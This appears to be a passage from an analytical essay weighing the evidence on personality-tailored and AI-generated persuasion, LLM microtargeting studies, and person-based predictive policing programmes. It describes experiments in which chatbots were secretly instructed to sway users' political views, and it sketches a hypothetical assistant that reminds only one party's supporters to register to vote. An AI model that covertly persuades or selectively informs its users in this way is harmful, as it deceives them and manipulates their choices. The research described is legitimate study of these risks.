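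Adverts that fitted the reader's personality got slightly higher ratings. For the original adverts, which people had written without any personality in mind, each standard deviation of mismatch between advert and reader lowered the rating by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in another. The drop was 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result could have been chance. The machine-written versions were cheap to produce, but matching them to readers had less effect than matching the originals.

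Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate that if adverts fitted their readers perfectly, instead of being off by the typical amount, about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 would be persuaded. But they count anyone who rates an advert above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes and intentions, but a person can find an advert persuasive and still vote as before.

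*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) describes experiments led by Matz that found larger benefits. People rated messages that GPT models had tailored to them as more persuasive than generic ones on consumer, political and health topics, especially when the messages matched their extraversion or openness. They sometimes also said they would pay more for the product.

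Xu and colleagues then asked why other teams had got inconsistent results. They had GPT-4 write messages promoting flu vaccination and smartwatches to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In the first study, with 189 Chinese participants, personality made a reliable difference only for the vaccine messages tailored to conscientiousness. One possible reason is that GPT-4 changed the argument as well as the style, as it did in the smartwatch messages. The version for less open people described health monitoring and payments, while the version for open people made a weaker argument, calling the watch "a timepiece of art" and saying little about what it did.

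In the second study, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to mention the same features in every version. Matching now had an effect in nearly every comparison, and in a third study, on five more topics, it had an effect in 16 of 18. Most effects were modest. The largest in the second study was a standardised difference of 0.45. With an effect of that size, if one person high in the trait and one person low in it were picked at random, the first would like the high-trait message more than the second would about 62% of the time.

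Regardless of personality, people also generally preferred an outgoing message for a music festival, a warm one for disaster relief and a dutiful one for a flu jab. For the festival, this general preference had a standardised effect size of 0.65 to 0.74, near or above the top of the range for matching messages to personality in the same study (0.27 to 0.68). An advertiser who knew nothing about its readers could get much of the benefit by writing the festival advert in an outgoing style for everybody.

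These ratings came from young, highly educated volunteers who did not have to buy anything. They saw the two versions side by side, which makes differences in style easier to notice than in a news feed.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews other research on tailored messages and reports mixed results. Some studies find that fitting messages to personality or values helps, while other large ones find that it adds little to a strong general prompt. In charity conversations, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect how much they gave. Companies have since replaced the models in Simchon's and Xu's experiments with better ones. The newer models probably write better tailored and general messages, so the advantage of tailoring may not grow.

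### From a guessed trait to a changed choice

The experiments with language models measured personality with questionnaires, and an advertiser usually has to guess it. Errors in the guess weaken the effect of the message. Let T be a person's true score on a trait, S the company's estimate of it, and r the correlation between them, with both scores in standard deviations. If each unit of T raises the person's response to a matching message by β, and the estimate tells the company nothing else relevant, the expected gain is

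E[gain | S] = β × r × S

If β were 0.30, a correlation of 0.40 would leave a gain of only 0.12 for each unit of the estimate.

*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 41 studies that covers both stages of targeting, inferring people's traits and tailoring messages to them. Digital traces predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, a correlation of about 0.22, which is enough to correctly place about 57% of people above or below the median. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that earlier meta-analyses found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait. Perla and colleagues found that the reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study was, and much less on the type of model or data. Personality-tailored messages had negligible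 effects on behaviour, and once the team controlled for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of the two stages was close to zero.

Wrong guesses may also harm a campaign. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals that addressed the wrong demographic group consistently did worse than generic appeals, while correctly addressed ones beat generic appeals in only one of two studies. If a wrong guess about personality does as much harm as a right one does good, a company that guesses correctly for 63% of people gets about a quarter of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and one that guesses correctly for 57% gets about a seventh.

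Perla's meta-analysis is the best single guide to the published evidence, and it makes the strong claims about psychographic targeting very hard to defend. It can't cover platforms' unpublished tests, though, and it reports average effects, so a few people may respond much more strongly than the average. For example, Matz and colleagues worried about online casinos advertising to people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling, and such a campaign might have almost no effect on most of its audience but ruin a few people.

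### What a profile's owner can do without persuading anyone

These results are strong evidence that a personality profile does not let its holder control an individual. About 99.985% of the women who saw a make-up advert matched to their personality bought nothing. The retailer gained an advantage only across the campaign as a whole, as in Benn and Lazar's account of stochastic manipulation. On Pettit's theory, an advert in a friendlier tone interferes with a choice only if it deceives or manipulates, as the casino advert might.

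Although there is evidence that personality-matched adverts barely work, the owner of a profile may still have considerable power, because many uses of a profile involve no persuasion. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They point out that vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to her family in a culture that would punish her for it. In a country that prosecutes gay men, the police could use a list with a precision of 15%, though most of the people they questioned would be straight.

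The platform can also do things that its advertisers can't. It decides who sees each advert, so it can run the properly randomised comparisons that outside researchers find difficult. Simchon and colleagues cite a report that Facebook had technology for identifying teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook apparently used it only in experiments and never offered it to advertisers, which resembles the ride-hailing company's position on battery levels. Perhaps no advertiser ever reached a teenager this way, and such adverts might have sold very little, but the teenagers had no say in whether Facebook would one day offer the service.

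## What microtargeting adds to political persuasion

In political campaigns, microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose or word messages for them. The data can include age, party, religion and stated opinions as well as personality. Evidence that a message changes people's minds is easily mistaken for evidence that a tailored message changes their minds more than a good general one would.

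### When a better fit helps

A campaign that doesn't target can still send everyone the message that works best on average. Targeting improves on this only if different people respond best to different messages. If τₘ(x) is the effect of message m on people with features x, the most that targeting can add is

gain = E[maxₘ τₘ(x)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(x)]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on people like them. The second is the average effect of the best single message.

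In an invented example, half the voters are young and half are old. Message A moves young voters 6 points towards the campaign's position and old voters 4 points. Message B moves young voters 4 points and old voters 5. Sending A to everyone shifts voters by an average of 5 points. Sending A to the young and B to the old shifts them by 5.5, so targeting adds half a point to what a good general message achieves. If B moved old voters by only 3 points, A would be the better message for both groups and targeting would add nothing, even though the two groups respond differently to A.

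In this example, voters move 5.5 points on average when they get the right message and 4 when they get the wrong one. A campaign that sorts a share p of each group correctly therefore moves voters by an average of 5.5p + 4(1 − p) points. It has to sort more than two-thirds of voters correctly to beat the 5 points it would get by sending A to everyone.

### Single messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues estimated this gain for adverts about American policy issues in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested the adverts on one group, used machine learning to work out which adverts persuaded which kinds of people, and chose adverts for new participants accordingly. In one experiment, this strategy was about 70% more persuasive than untargeted messages. The advantage depended heavily on the issue. Targeted and untargeted adverts both changed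 opinions on a universal basic income, but only targeted adverts clearly changed opinions on an immigration policy. The benefit was smaller in a second experiment, which covered a less common campaign situation.

Targeting by several attributes worked no better than targeting by one, and a campaign that needs only one attribute has little use for a detailed forecast of each voter. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." The 70% gain is consistent with this because it is a gain on a small effect. If the best general advert moves people by 2 points, a 70% improvement adds 1.4 points.

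Language models can write a new message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for 8,587 people while they took a survey. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own demographic and political attributes. Others read a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, or an untailored one written to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

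| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untailored | Tailored to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average of all four | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

GPT-4's messages persuaded people, but tailoring them did not help. On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Each extra attribute used for tailoring added only about 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Views on renewable energy barely changed, perhaps because most people already supported it.

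In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in two experiments with American adults, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on what schools should teach (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Most of these approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did no better than the general one, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

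Neither result rules out a small benefit. The figures from Hackenburg and Margetts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of a little under one. Two psychologists warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't personalise persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they had never drawn that conclusion.

### Conversations

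*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did most to suggest a large benefit from microtargeting. The study assigned 900 people to ten-minute live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how much participants agreed with their opponent's side before and after the debate.

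The best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%. But that figure compares it with human debaters who had no data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human debaters, a difference that could be chance. To isolate the effect of the data, one has to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The data therefore raised the odds by about 49%, not 81%. The original article reported this gain as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so the experiment can't establish that the data helped. Human debaters did no better with the same data than without it.

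In October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the larger figure, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and called the role of personalisation decisive. Its experiment gave every model personalised texts, so it could not test the effect of personalisation. A month earlier, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised assistants, had described the effect of personalisation on political persuasion as small.

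The best evidence for "small" comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The team tried three ways of personalising:

- It put the person's initial opinion, and their written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
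- It trained models on earlier conversations together with people's opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- It trained a second model on the same information to pick whichever reply it expected to persuade this person most.

Together, the microtargeting methods added 0.43 points (range 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point on its own. By comparison, an instruction to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive.

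An effect of 0.43 points is too small for most studies to detect. If opinion shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, reliably detecting it takes more than 19,000 people in each of two groups. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 people across all their conditions, so their null result is compatible with the small gain found later.

A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. If the part due to personalisation faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points of it would be left.

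### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the persuader knew | Format | What tailoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | One or more traits, used to pick a tested advert | Adverts | About 70% in one experiment, less in another |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine attributes | One written message | No detectable gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and political beliefs | One written message | No detectable gain |
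| Salvi and colleagues | Six attributes | Ten-minute debate | 49% higher odds, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Conversation | 0.43 points |

Studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages did 1.7 points better than mistargeted ones and 1.4 points worse than untailored ones. A researcher who had tested only the first pair might have reported that targeting works. The personality experiments in the previous section often compared matched messages with mismatched ones, which makes a gain easier to find. The 81% gain over human debaters also includes everything that GPT-4 does better than a person typing under time pressure.

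Microtargeting also depends on the data and on how well the model uses them. Tappin and colleagues measured which adverts persuaded which people, whereas GPT-4 had to guess this from a list of attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or assume they all hold one typical view, and so write messages that readers find stereotyped. Similarly, the answers of the digital twins described earlier varied less than real people's. Even people's written reasons for their opinions, which ought to be more useful than their age, added little in the British experiments.

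One possible explanation is that conversation already tailors the message to some extent. People who explain why they disagree show the model which objections to answer, even if it has no personal data on them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for reading a static message. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. Their motivational interviewer supplied no new information and was usually the least persuasive, which fits the British finding that conversations with more factual claims persuaded more.

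Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Simchon's team asked people how persuasive they found an advert, and such ratings are easier to change than opinions. Argyle and colleagues cite earlier microtargeting research in which results differed for party support, voting intention and actual votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A gain on an opinion scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean a gain in votes.

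### Tailoring to the body

All these studies used information that people had given in a survey. A headset or watch can collect data that people don't choose to disclose and mostly can't control. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions on topics such as education, social media and the cost of living. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size after every turn, either secretly or openly, and was instructed to infer their state and adjust its tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

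While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the readings. People moved at least one point towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

These are large differences, but the study was very small, and the range for the shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points. The design also can't show that reading people correctly made the chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers switched the sensing off, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a tone. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, and that style might have been more persuasive regardless of the readings. Giving the chatbot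 somebody else's heartbeat would have tested whether accuracy mattered, as the wrongly tailored messages did for GPT-4.

Telling people about the sensing cut the chatbot's advantage in ratings from 1.42 points to 0.33, but did not clearly reduce its advantage in changing opinions. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the fall in ratings. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of personality-tailored political adverts. Pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of targeting, so people can apparently respond to tailoring even when they know about it.

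### Chatbots and campaign adverts

AI is now strong at general persuasion, at least in surveys. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. More recent models do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and compared four with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

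The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for reduced tuition at state colleges by 20.3 points, and a video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault stopped the minimum-wage video from playing, so the team estimated its effect at 5.9 points using an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants.

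This comparison does not measure the effect of microtargeting, because the researchers did not vary what the chatbots knew about people. The video was also short, whereas the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a similar pattern with donations. Claude Opus 4.6 used one fixed strategy, giving information about what a donation would achieve, and the share of people it persuaded to donate was 6 percentage points higher than the share persuaded by expert humans.

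### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a company secretly tries to persuade the users of an ordinary assistant.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. Participants who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever a natural opening came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation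 on the subject at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 (range −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (range 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity alone doesn't explain the small effect, because even among people who did hear the chatbot argue its side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. This is possibly because a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument. A typical covert conversation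 included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one.

The researchers also predicted who would be easiest to reach. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations through the covert instructions and counted how often the chatbot would have found an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they changed their minds no more than the bottom third did.

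The experiment did not test microtargeting. The covert instructions varied with each person's prior opinion only in which side to argue, and every group had the same personalised assistant. The experiment does show how much a survey can overstate persuasion in daily life. The covert effect was about as large as the effect of campaign adverts on how much voters like a candidate, which political scientists describe as small. If personalisation adds as little to such passing remarks as it did to the British conversations, it would make almost no difference.

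The study may have underestimated the risk. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive, though other experiments show such training can work. Participants also knew they were in a study. On the other hand, few people hold firm views on basic income, and the researchers expect covert persuasion to have even less effect in a heated election.

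### What a small effect says about power

These findings are hard to reconcile with the fear that anyone who holds a voter's data can decide how that person votes. A gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, or even one several times larger, leaves nearly everyone's opinion almost unchanged. A campaign might still benefit from such a gain across an electorate, which is the concern about stochastic manipulation, but it would not control any particular person.

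The results matter to republicans such as Pettit as well as to liberals such as Carter. In Pettit's theory, domination depends on what a powerful party could do at will, so a party that cannot change someone's mind does not dominate them through persuasion, whatever it intends. If a profile barely improves a party's ability to persuade someone, losing control of that profile adds almost nothing to this kind of domination.

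In these experiments, whoever writes the chatbot's instructions has the larger power. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company could instruct its assistant to persuade people with false statistics without using any personal data. Doing so would misrepresent people's options, which Pettit counts as interference.

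Measuring the average shift in opinion also misses what someone with predictions about individuals can do without changing minds. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users who have not yet registered to vote, half of them supporters of party A and half of party B, and it can infer a user's party from past conversations with 85% accuracy. The company has it remind only the users it classifies as A's supporters about the registration deadline. The reminder reaches 42,500 of A's supporters and 7,500 of B's. If it leads 2 in every 100 of them to vote who otherwise would not have, A gains 850 votes and B gains 150. The reminder contains no argument, so an experiment on persuasion would record no effect. If users reasonably expect the assistant to tell everyone about deadlines, its silence also misleads those it doesn't remind.

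An experiment on persuasion also doesn't show who could stop the company. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion hurts a company's business, because users notice it and may leave. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it as much as the control group did, and sent it about as many messages over the eight weeks. Their unease would restrain a company only if they could switch to another assistant and could find out what this one had been told to do.

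## What happened when police acted on predictions about people

In person-based predictive policing, a police force scores or lists named people by their estimated risk of committing or suffering crime. Officers can already stop people, search them, fine them and take them to jail without a forecast, whereas a chatbot has to persuade people. Officers use the forecast to choose whom to use those powers on.

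### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012 to find those most likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for RAND, a policy research organisation. The model used shared arrests to link people to homicide victims. If police had arrested Adam with Ben, and Ben was later killed, Adam had a first-degree link to a victim. If police had also arrested Carl with Adam, Carl had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and converted the totals into a risk of being killed that rose faster and faster as links accumulated. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times the general public's. The modellers distrusted such figures and capped the score at "500+".

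The score estimated a person's risk of being killed rather than of killing someone. In March 2013 police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 names. It was supposed to include the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 districts and everyone whose score was at the cap, though headquarters staff also used their own judgment. Commanders got almost no guidance on how to use the list. RAND's team observed 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned it. Most commanders simply told officers to contact the people on the list.

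Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicide victims, and three of them (0.7%) were on the list. About 0.7% of the people on the list became homicide victims, and 6.8% were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. The homicide rate among listed people was about 230 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, but homicide is so rare that very few people on the list were killed.

Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with people who had similar scores and records but were not on it. The listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when police introduced the list, but the researchers found a similar drop when they used any of the previous six months as the start date, so the decline had probably already begun.

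Police did pay more attention to people on the list. The odds that an officer recorded at least one street contact with a person rose by 48%, and the odds of arrest for a shooting nearly tripled. The arrest result is fragile because it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The department said that after a shooting, officers searched this list of likely victims for suspects. The evaluators thought this might have helped police identify more shooters, but noted that no court had reviewed the use of predictions to single people out for police scrutiny.

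Some of that scrutiny may have produced weak cases. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, found that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result. Officers may have been more willing to arrest them on weak evidence. However, the thesis measured eligibility for the list rather than actual placement on it, and headquarters had not strictly followed its own cut-off.

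The department then greatly expanded the scoring. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, for any reason. Someone who had been shot but had no arrests got no score. The later model used a person's age at latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and the number of times they had been shot or assaulted. It counted arrests even if a court later acquitted the person.

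Officers often misread these scores. About 16% of people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed 95%, and an intelligence officer believed all of them were. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so nobody could lower theirs by staying out of trouble. It also shared scores with the county sheriff and prosecutors, although senior staff told inspectors that no outside agency had them.

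The department closed the programme in November 2019. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five, and the department was already using the fifth by the time RAND published its study of the first. The developers did report better accuracy for a later list. Of its top 400 people, 29% were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which is a large improvement but still means that most were not.

### Home visits in Pasco County

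In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began using predictions to produce a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that deputies made repeated "prolific offender checks" at people's homes and looked for reasons to cite the household, such as long grass, a missing house number, an unvaccinated pet or tinted windows on a parked car. Wilson wrote the report for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented four residents.

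One plaintiff, Robert Jones, said that deputies came to his home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016, arrested his son 16 times and arrested Jones himself six times, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. In body-camera footage, deputies knock on a plaintiff's window late at night and tell him to come out for a citation. The lawyers found an email in which a deputy described the aim as making people on the list "move away or go to prison". Another deputy listed among his achievements helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses, and his supervisor praised him. When it filed the case, the Institute for Justice (2021) reported that a former deputy had described orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

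These accounts come from the plaintiffs' side, but the sheriff's office conceded the main points in a settlement in December 2024, on the eve of trial. It agreed that the checks had violated the Constitution by going beyond the permission any visitor has to knock on a door, interfering with family relationships, and infringing the plaintiffs' liberty without due process. A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

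The office appears never to have published how many people on its list went on to offend, and the data it used give little reason to trust its predictions. Alongside the offender list, it flagged schoolchildren as "at risk" for a single D grade in a semester, for three or four absences in a quarter, or for having been the victim of a personal crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*. The *Tampa Bay Times*, which investigated the programme in 2020, found that property crime had fallen about as much in neighbouring jurisdictions as in Pasco, where violent crime had risen.

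### Points for being stopped in Los Angeles

In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department launched Operation LASER, whose designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. One part of it listed "chronic offenders". Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, for a past arrest with a handgun and for a violent crime on their record. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each police area was supposed to keep a list of its 12 highest scorers and send officers a bulletin about each one.

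*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2019) found that practice had drifted far from this design. Of the eight areas inspectors visited, five picked people based on informal tips from officers, and two ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 255 had detailed scores. Among those 255, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun arrests. Nobody can calculate the list's precision, because the department never specified what it predicted a "chronic offender" would do, or by when.

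Nearly 30% of the entries in the database recorded no police activity, and officers who tried to check on someone listed usually failed to find them. Many other entries recorded arrests and stops, but the inspectors mostly could not tell whether the list had prompted those actions. They found only one misconduct complaint that seemed to result from someone being on the list.

The evidence that LASER reduced crime is just as weak. The department's research partner credited LASER with cutting homicides in the pilot area from 36 to 16 in a year. But LASER also sent patrols to gun-crime hotspots, so the fall cannot be attributed to the list. The inspectors found that violent crime fell 5% inside those hotspots and 4% outside them between 2017 and 2018. The department suspended the list in August 2018 and ended LASER in 2019.

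### Amsterdam's Top400

In 2011 Amsterdam launched the Top600, a list of repeat offenders who would receive both swift punishment and social care. It later added the Top400, for young people who had committed no serious offence but who officials feared would. On 1 July 2016 the city put 125 people on the Top400 using ProKid+, a police model that estimated whether someone aged 12 to 18 would ever commit a robbery. The model used police records about the young person, incidents at their address and people they had been involved in incidents with.

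PILP's *Top400* (2022), a critical study based on more than 4,000 pages of released documents, describes life on the list. For at least two years, an official called a director coordinated everything public bodies did about each young person. Schools had to report absences to the director, who could ask street coaches to watch the young person and report back. Care agencies screened younger brothers and sisters. Directors told the city that the label was stigmatizing and that police constantly asked one boy for his identity card. Some of the 125 had no serious criminal element in their record.

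The mayor disputed much of this. In a 2022 letter to Amsterdam's city council, *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak*, she wrote that the model had been a one-off trial, that everyone it selected had been arrested as a suspect at least once, and that staff had checked each case by hand. The city dropped ProKid+ because families found its weighting of risk factors too hard to follow. It went back to fixed criteria, mainly two arrests (one for a serious crime) and three warning signs such as truancy.

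The city called ProKid+ scientifically validated, but neither account reports how many of the 125 went on to commit a robbery. The nearest evidence on crime is about the older Top600 list. *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (NL Times, 2025) reports that research for the justice ministry in 2023 found slightly less reoffending in a comparable group of people not on the list. The researchers suggested that the problems of people on the list may have been too severe for the approach to help, and that staff may not have carried it out as planned.

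From 2026 a single new approach replaces both lists, according to Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a participating neighbouring town. Officials will regularly check whether keeping someone in the programme is proportionate, and they have dropped the goal of steering siblings away from crime because it stigmatised families. Bodies such as the police and prisons can now nominate people, and the partners decide case by case. That could prevent absurd listings, but it also gives officials more discretion than a fixed rule would. Much will depend on the planned independent oversight committee.

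### Britain's homicide-prediction project

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British government study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed *Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment*. The Ministry of Justice wanted to know whether data from police and other official sources could better identify people likely to kill. Statewatch said the study used records of between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims of crime, and markers of poor mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that the study was for research and used data only on people with at least one conviction.

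Homicide is so rare that even a good model would mostly flag people who will never kill. Suppose that in a hypothetical population of 500,000 people, 250 will commit a homicide, and a model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 200 future killers and nearly 25,000 other people, so only about 0.8% of those flagged would go on to kill.

If the ministry's account is right, nobody has acted on these forecasts, and the people they cover are like the rider whose fare the company could raise but hasn't. Unlike the company, though, the state could use such a score in decisions about supervision or release from prison.

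### Whether people knew and could object

| Programme | Did listed people know? | Could they object? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | In the pilot, only one district of 22 formally notified them | The inspector general describes no way to appeal |
| Pasco County | Yes, once deputies kept coming | Only by suing, which took more than three years |
| Los Angeles | Four of the eight areas inspected sent letters | No; the department proposed appeals only for a later redesign |
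| Amsterdam | Families got a letter, but the city told staff not to name ProKid+ | They could question the director, who could ask for a review |
| Britain | No; the project became public through freedom of information requests | The ministry says it made no decisions about individuals |

Police often kept these programmes secret for longer than they had any plausible need to. According to View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, journalists had to sue for Chicago's algorithm, and a police official said the department had withheld it in case gangs used it to work out which of their rivals were at risk. In Florida, an appeal court ruled that the Pasco sheriff had unlawfully withheld records about the programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case.

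Knowing why the police were targeting them was not enough for families to stop it either. In Pasco, a deputy told a mother he was citing her because her son was on the list, but this gave her no way to stop the citations. Amsterdam's families had people to talk to, and a coalition of campaigners won some changes. EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) recounts that the city agreed to end covert observation by street coaches and to limit what it shared with schools. But the mayor refused a settlement that would have compensated the young people ProKid+ had selected, and the campaigners dropped their planned lawsuit because the changes had weakened their case.

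### How police records confirm their own forecasts

Police forecasts learn from police records, which depend partly on where officers look. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 60 past offences in the first and 40 in the second. The police department has one patrol, which finds ten offences a day wherever it goes.

1. The forecast ranks the first neighbourhood higher, so the patrol goes there.
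2. It discovers ten offences, and the records now show 70 and 40.
3. The next day's forecast favours the first neighbourhood even more strongly.
4. After 30 days the records show 360 and 40. The model puts 90% of crime in the first neighbourhood, though the true share is still half.

Splitting the patrol's time in proportion to the records doesn't fix this. The patrol would find six offences a day in the first neighbourhood and four in the second, so the records would keep showing the mistaken 60:40 split. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that if one area has even slightly more crime, proportional patrols can eventually concentrate there almost completely. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose giving discoveries less weight in places that officers visit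 more. In the example, dividing the six offences by 0.6 and the four by 0.4 gives the correct figure of ten in each neighbourhood.

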